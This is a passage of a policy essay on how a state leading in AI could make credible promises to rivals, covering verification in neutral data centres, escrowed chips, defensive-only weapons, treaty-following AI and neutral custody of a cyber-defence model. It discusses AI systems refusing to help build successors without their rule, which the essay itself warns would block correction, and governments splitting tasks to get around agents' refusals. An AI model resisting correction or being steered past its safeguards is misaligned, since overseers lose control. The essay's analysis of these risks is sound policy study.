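Harack and colleagues say the difficulty of checking depends on how sensitive the information is, how much an inspector learns beyond the point in question, and how much the other side's spies already know. Sharing a list of its data centres might be harmless for a company but dangerous for an army that expects the enemy to bomb them.

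One technical reply is to let a computer do the inspecting and report only "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues describe how this could work in a neutral data centre:

1. While the leader trains or runs a model, its hardware makes commitments to the data and code involved.
2. The leader later brings the data and code to the neutral centre in encrypted form.
3. The centre's computers check them against the commitments, so the leader cannot substitute something more innocent.
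4. The rival's tests run on them. The leader does not see the tests in detail, because it could otherwise prepare a model that passed them and still broke the rules.
5. Only the result leaves the building.

This protects large secrets very well. Even 10,000 yes-or-no answers contain only 1,250 bytes of information, less than a page of text, while the weights of a leading model can fill hundreds of billions of bytes. But a single answer can reveal a small secret. If the test checks whether a power grid still has a particular flaw, a "yes" may be all an attacker needs. So the two sides would have to agree on the questions as well as the machinery.

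They would also have to trust the building. Harack and colleagues suggest putting it in a neutral country, with guards from both sides, and letting nothing in or out unless both agree. Each side might keep the right to wipe all the computers if it feared an attack. Construction could start soon, but some of the security problems have no publicly known solution. Harack's 2026 article still describes the centre as something to build. Scher and Thiergart offer a cruder alternative, giving inspectors more physical access while the technology is immature. This would be quicker but would make Coe and Vaynman's problem worse.

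### Which safety work rivals could share

Rivals might trust a check more if they had designed it together. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, examined whether states could do this safely. They assessed four areas of research for the risks that joint work might make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than the leader, reveal secrets about other sensitive technology, or give a hostile partner a chance to do harm.

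| Area | More capable AI everywhere | More help for the rival | Secrets revealed | Chances to do harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verification methods | Unlikely in most cases | Often avoidable | Possible, for example about chips | A partner could plant a weakness that hides cheating |
| Shared procedures and standards | Unlikely on established topics | Minimal | Avoidable | None directly, though states may bend standards in their favour |
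| Shared computers and software | Possible | Possible, but hard to hide on a shared system | Possible | Open to misuse and tampering |
| Tests of AI systems | Unlikely directly | Possible, since good tests can bring out hidden abilities | Likely for tests of cyberattack skills, less so for others | Depends on how much access partners get |

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and shared procedures are the most suitable areas for cooperation between rivals. They suggest developing verification tools in the open and paying outsiders to find weaknesses, to make it harder for a partner to plant one. They also point to the Open Skies Treaty, which lets countries photograph each other's territory from the air, but only with approved cameras of limited resolution. Checks on AI could similarly limit what they reveal to the inspector.

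Their ranking is a judgement based on examples, and they did not try to weigh each area's benefits against its risks. Still, it suggests a sensible order for two governments that distrust each other. They could first agree on what counts as an AI incident, as Bucknall and colleagues propose. The United States and China left this undefined in 2026. The two governments could also develop ways to prove which model is running before either had a model to share. Joint tests of a flaw-finding model would be much harder, because they could reveal how each side attacks and what it most needs to defend.

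### What inspection cannot predict

If all these methods worked perfectly, the rival would know that the protection was good, that it had the leader's best model, that nothing was hidden in it, and that nobody was misusing it. The rival still wouldn't know what the leader would decide next year, because of the power shift and type shift problems that Patell and Guest describe.

The surveys mostly leave this problem to politics. Harack and colleagues explain how a state could prove that it is providing the agreed model over the internet. But they say that a promise to continue providing it depends on political commitments, because the state still controls the data centres. On the morning of 12 June 2026, a perfect check would have confirmed that Anthropic's foreign customers were using the model they had been promised, but the American government's order cut them off hours later.

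Frequent checks could at least give the rival an early warning. If inspectors visited every month, the leader could break its promise for up to a month before they noticed. Continuous monitoring might cut that delay to minutes. But the warning would help only if the rival could still defend itself, find another supplier or punish the leader.

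## Arrangements meant to make the promise binding

The leader could give a rival something it can't take back, or put something of its own at risk, so that the rival has some way to respond if the leader betrays it. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) distinguishes soft arrangements, which make breaking a commitment less attractive, from hard ones, which remove the option. For example, an army that burns its boats before a battle has made a hard commitment because it can no longer retreat.

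Most of the arrangements below are designs that nobody has tried with advanced AI, and each has at best a partial precedent. They are weaker evidence than an experiment or a diplomatic record, because a design can look sound until someone has a strong reason to cheat.

| Arrangement | Closest precedent | What the precedent lacks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delivery in stages | American help to guard Russia's nuclear material | The fences did not protect Russia from the United States |
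| A copy that the rival owns | Open-source software | Attackers can get copies too |
| Valuable assets as a pledge | Deposits with a third party in business deals | States have no court to enforce the deal |
| Tools that can only defend | Automatic guns that protect warships | The ship can still attack |
| Automatic loss of assets | The rule for restoring sanctions on Iran | Governments still had to apply the sanctions |
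| Rules in the AI's instructions | Models that refuse harmful requests | Users often get around the refusals |
| Joint control | The American-Soviet space mission of the 1970s | It protected neither side |

### Delivery that the leader cannot undo

Suppose a leading state gets a better flaw-finding model every six months and agrees to give its rival each model before using the next one. If a delivery doesn't arrive, the rival learns that something is wrong while it is only one or two models behind. If the leading state had only promised to share everything at the end, the rival might be ten models behind before it found out.

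Staged delivery fails if a single advance is large enough to decide the contest, because the leader would then gain more by breaking the agreement than by keeping it. The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as an advance, since a developer can improve a model a little every week.

Aarne and Petrie consider using special AI chips to enforce the deliveries. The leader's chips would not run a new model until other states had received it. They think this would be difficult without a trusted third party to hold the model in between. More likely, states would expect the leader to share its best models, perhaps at a market price, and would retaliate in other ways if it did not.

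A rival that owned a copy of the model could keep using it whatever the leader or its government later decided. But handing over copies could also spread a dangerous capability, because the rival could train the model to attack or have it stolen. To address this, Aarne and Petrie propose supplying a sealed copy that runs only on secure chips. The rival could use the model privately but could not extract its weights or remove its safeguards, and the leader could not take it back.

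This would be an excellent compromise if the chips worked. Patell and Guest note that the chips may need several more years of development, and a single altered chip might be enough to copy the weights. Until then, the leader could hand over finished repairs instead of the model. This is much safer but protects only against flaws that someone has already found. The leader could also wait to share the model until other developers had similar ones, when another copy would add little danger but also little protection.

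### Assets the leader would lose

Money works poorly as something for a leader to place in escrow with a third party, because the leader has to get it back eventually and could attack the day after the last repayment. Patell and Guest suggest using computing power instead. The leading state would house many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them over the internet. It could leave them there indefinitely, and the host could seize or destroy them if the leader attacked the rival.

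Alternatively, the host could return the assets some years after the leader's AI reached an agreed level. That would give the rival a limited period of safety to negotiate or catch up.

The expected loss must exceed what an aggressive leader would gain from domination, which was 60 in the earlier example. Suppose the chips abroad are worth 80 to the leader, but the host has only a 70% chance of destroying them before the leader recovers them. The expected loss is then 56, so the pledge fails even though the chips are worth more than the gain from domination. They would have to be worth at least 86.

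A leader that could overpower its rival could probably also raid the country hosting the chips. Patell and Guest reply that the host could destroy the chips as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to strike both countries at once. This reply helps against a leader with a modest advantage, but it is weak if the leader can disarm a nuclear power, because capturing a few data centres would be easier than disarming one. Spreading the chips among several countries would make a raid harder but would also give more governments a chance to blackmail the leader.

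Economic growth could also weaken the pledge, since AI might make today's chips trivial to replace. The leader could add to the pledge as its economy grew. Patell and Guest also mention pledging things that AI cannot make more abundant, such as prized historical artefacts, but it is hard to imagine a government giving up world domination to keep them.

Escrow is much more practical between firms. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) lists escrow payments among existing ways to enforce commitments, and suggests that AI agents could connect to them. A developer could deposit $500 million with a bank, which would pay the money to a competitor if the developer stopped protecting that competitor. A firm could offer a foreign state the same deposit, but the firm's government would have little reason to care about the money.

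A host country might also be too afraid to act against the leader's chips. Automatic degradation is meant to remove the need for the host to decide. Sensors would detect a first strike by the leader, and a mechanism would then lock or destroy some of the leader's key assets, for example by cutting power to its military data centres.

The sanctions rule in the Iran agreement worked somewhat like automatic degradation, because a complaint from any one participant would bring the sanctions back unless the Security Council voted otherwise. A similar vote could stop degradation after a false alarm, but a leader powerful enough to dominate its rivals might also be able to control the vote.

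Without some way to stop the mechanism, errors could be disastrous. A detector that wrongly reported an attack on one day in 1,000 would have about a 31% chance of doing so at least once in a year. The rival would also have a reason to fake the signal, since this would disable the leader's data centres without an attack. Locking the assets for a week rather than destroying them would reduce the harm from an error, but it would also reduce the penalty for breaking the promise. Patell and Guest think the United States would be very unlikely to accept any arrangement this drastic today. It would have good reason to refuse this one even if it never intended to attack anyone.

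### Shields that cannot attack

In *Engines of Creation*, a 1980s book, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed a kind of weapon he called an active shield, an automated system "designed to protect without threatening". One of his examples was a missile defence in space that would fire only at a massive flight of missiles, whichever side had launched them. No general would control it from day to day, and it would obstruct any attacker, as mountain ranges did in earlier wars.

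The leader could build such a shield alone and let other countries inspect the designs, components and production, or the two sides could build it together. Drexler argued that inspectors could learn what the system did without learning how to make it. Such inspections would address the fear that a rival would copy the technology, but not Carlucci's worry, because the Soviets might have been able to defeat the American shield just by knowing what it did.

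Critics of Reagan's programme also doubted that its weapons would be purely defensive. The Los Angeles Times' *SDI, a Two-Edged Sword* pointed out that lasers able to deal with the Soviet Union's 1,400 booster rockets could also start more than a million fires in 12 hours, compared with about 6,400 a day in the whole United States. *Technical Evaluation of Offensive Uses of SDI*, a Stanford paper, noted that an offensive system has less demanding requirements than a defensive one, so the programme might favour attack.

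The same laser could therefore be part of a shield or a weapon, depending on what controls it. Patell and Guest, drawing on a 2024 thesis by Ben Garfinkel, argue that the rival would need to be confident that the leader could not remove those controls and was not building replacement weapons without them. The constrained weapons would also have to make up a large part of the leader's arsenal. Finally, the shield would have to be impossible for either side to fool. The leader might want to make the shield detect an attack that had not happened, so that the leader could fire first, while the rival might want to hide a real attack. Each side would then have a reason to negotiate for firing rules that it secretly knew how to trick.

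Simpler limits might be easier to agree on. For example, a missile could disable itself on entering the rival's airspace. It would only have to determine its location, which is easier than determining who had started a war.

Existing weapons give the idea limited support. Heller (2023) notes that militaries have long used autonomous weapons for defence, such as the Phalanx system, which protects warships at close range. But protecting a warship also makes it more useful for attack. *Swords and Shields*, an article from Georgetown University, finds that autonomous weapons have mostly served tactical defence so far, but that their overall effect on attack and defence is unclear.

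Aarne and Petrie suggest that AI could help a weapon apply a more flexible rule. A drone controlled by a language model might distinguish offence from defence and refuse to take part in an attack. They call this one of their most speculative ideas and note that the distinction itself is tricky. If the rival is about to launch a missile, destroying the launcher could be defence or a first strike.

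In *Coercive Cooperation*, a more recent essay, Drexler argues that advanced AI could design and verify defences good enough to make both sides secure, and that states overlook this option because they assume it is impossible. In his illustration, each side gets a payoff of 95 if both choose defence. If only one seeks domination, it gets 100 and the other loses 100. Drexler believes that confident, well-informed states would choose defence. But with his numbers, a state that expected the other to choose defence would still gain 5 by seeking domination. His argument therefore depends on defences that already work well enough to make such an attempt fail.

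### Rules in the AI's own instructions

A leading state could also try to make its AI systems refuse to help with an attack. Developers write model specifications, documents that describe how an AI system should behave, and train the system to follow them. Patell and Guest suggest that these specifications include respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the United Nations Charter.

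Even an imperfect rule would strengthen a bare promise, because officials who wanted to attack would first have to remove the rule. The government could make it harder to do this quietly. Patell and Guest suggest a public process for changing the specification, audits whenever someone removes a rule, and strict limits on who can use the unrestricted model.

*Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) proposes a version based on treaties. An AI agent would normally obey its government but would check its plans against the text of a particular treaty:

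1. The agent receives an instruction and works out what it would have to do.
2. It considers whether any of those steps, or the goal itself, would break the treaty.
3. It refuses the steps that would, and carries out the rest.

The agent would do this checking in its written reasoning. *Mind The Gap* (2026) describes this as a technical gap, because the proposal assumes that an AI system can really reflect on a legal question and then refuse to act. Written reasoning is also becoming a less reliable guide to what a model will do. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, cautiously call the broader idea of AI that follows the law "plausibly desirable".

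A determined government might also get around the agents' refusal by dividing the work. It could ask one agent to look for weaknesses in a program, another to write a test that exploits them, and a third to send the test to a list of addresses. Each task might look legal on its own. Even agents that followed the treaty perfectly could invent a sensor that the military later used to find the rival's submarines.

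Rules may also disappear when the leader builds its next AI system. To prevent this, each system could refuse to help build a successor that lacked the rule. Patell and Guest consider this extremely difficult and potentially dangerous, because developers need to be able to correct an AI system with the wrong goals. The technique could also preserve a foolish or malicious rule. For example, a ban on all action in foreign networks could stop a country from shutting down its own runaway agent on a foreign server.

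The two governments could reduce this danger by choosing a narrow rule and allowing changes that both approve. They could also give the rule an expiry date, though an aggressive leader might just wait for it to pass. These measures cannot fully resolve the conflict, because the rival wants a rule that the leader cannot change, while the leader needs to be able to fix mistakes. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) similarly argues that commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. It also warns of a commitment race, in which competitors hurry to bind themselves to incompatible positions. For instance, two countries might each instruct their military systems never to give up the same island.

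### A cyber-defence model in neutral hands

Joint control would leave people in charge without giving the leader the final say. Keyworth wanted this for space defences, but it might be easier with software. Suppose a leading state deposits the weights of its best flaw-finding model with a neutral body in a third country, and that body runs the model for both the leader and its rival. Each government sends its code in encrypted form, the model examines it on sealed computers, and the owner of the code receives a repair. If both countries use the same software, both receive the repair at the same time.

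The first thing to settle would be who could switch the service off.

| Who can stop it | Main advantage | Main danger |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Either government | Either can react quickly to an accident | The leader can end the rival's protection in a crisis |
| Both governments together | The service stays on during a dispute | One government can keep a faulty model running |
| The neutral body | It can act quickly without taking sides | Both governments will put pressure on it |

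A mixture would probably work best. Each government could stop the model from examining or repairing that government's own systems, but not the other's. After an accident, the neutral body could pause the whole service for up to three days, then would have to restart it unless both governments objected.

The leader could still cut off spare parts or threaten the host country, so the body would need a stock of chips and its own power supply. A dispute with the host might also disrupt the arrangement, as when Russia lost its radar in Azerbaijan after disagreeing about the rent. But an order like the American one of June 2026 could not recall model weights already abroad.

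The leader would have to supply most updates, because its engineers would know the model best. Since an update could contain a hidden weakness, the rival would want time to test it. The body could keep running the old version until both governments approved the new one. A suspicious rival could then refuse an update without losing its existing protection, though that protection would slowly become outdated.

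The most serious problem with neutral custody is that the leader may build a better model. Suppose the leader's next model can find 1,000 flaws in the rival's software, and the model in custody has already found 950 of them. Even if the rival has repaired all 950, 50 flaws remain, and the leader may need only one to break in. A model that finds 95% of the flaws could therefore give much less than 95% of the protection.

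The agreement could require the leader to deposit each successor model with a neutral custodian before using it on foreign software, and to forfeit the chips it had placed in escrow if it did not. But to enforce this, the rival would have to detect a model that the leader had not declared, which is the hardest thing to verify. Neutral custody can keep an old model available, but the rival still has to trust the leader to deposit the new one.

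Either side could also misuse the model. A government might submit a program that its opponent uses and claim to be protecting only its own copy. The body could return repairs without working attacks, but a skilled attacker can find the flaw by comparing the old program with the repaired one. A model like Mythos might then write an attack within an hour, so a country that took weeks to install its repairs would be in more danger than one that installed them overnight.

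The body could wait up to perhaps two weeks for both sides to be ready before releasing a repair. While it waited, it would hold a list of serious unrepaired flaws in both countries' systems, making it one of the world's most attractive targets for spies. It should keep that list as short as possible, even if that sometimes means releasing a repair before the slower side is ready.

Two competing firms could use a simpler version, in which an independent company runs the model under a contract that courts would enforce. A firm that wanted to protect a foreign state would probably need its own government's permission to send the weights abroad. It should get that permission and deliver the weights before a crisis, because the government would be most likely to refuse during one.

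### Staying level, or not building it at all

Since a successor can escape nearly all of these arrangements, some writers would rather prevent one side from getting far ahead. Aarne and Petrie list several ways to do this. States could limit the size of their models or the number of chips they use, or move all leading AI development into one international project. They could also give each other a veto, with each group of states able to disable much of the other's computing power. Aarne and Petrie expect that states would rarely use the veto, but that it would help those who had fallen behind demand a slowdown or a share of the technology.

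A limit on chips would be fairly easy to check, but it would not stop one state from developing better algorithms. The veto, which would let each state disable the other's chips, could create a new first-strike problem because one state might use it before the other could. One remedy would be a command that disabled both states' chips together.

Leaders would much rather promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, because they could then keep their lead. Aarne and Petrie point out that a rival has the most bargaining power before it falls far behind, so it may do better to demand a balance early than to accept such a promise later.

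Drexler thought a stable balance was too much to hope for. In *Engines of Creation* he argued that with advanced AI, "a lag of a single day could be fatal". In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, the RAND researcher Michael Mazarr expects AI to advance in many small steps and at different speeds in different fields, so that no single moment would give one country total control. He would have the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, but would rely mainly on each country watching the other closely, keeping up in AI, and making its infrastructure and its ability to retaliate hard to destroy.

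Under Mazarr's plan, each country would own and control most of its protection, which is a great advantage. The plan suits a contest between two strong states better than one in which the rival is already far behind. It may also do little to slow the race, since two countries determined to keep up with each other have good reason to hurry. If AI made one country much stronger within a few months, the other might not have time to adapt.

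Others would prefer that nobody build such powerful systems. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which draws on work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues against waiting to shut down AI research, because the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time. Drexler argued in the 1980s that a worldwide ban would be nearly impossible to negotiate or enforce. AI advances in small, useful steps with no natural stopping point, and software is easy to hide. A ban that only democracies obeyed would give the lead to a more repressive state.

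His point about hiding software is weaker now for the largest models, because inspectors could count the chips used to train them. Better algorithms could make it stronger again.

A ban or a limit is also a promise that someone could break. But a rival that discovered the violation early would still be strong enough to respond, while one that had accepted a promise of protection might discover the betrayal only after it had become helpless. The drawback is that a ban or limit might delay better vaccines and software repairs for everyone, including countries that had no part in the race.
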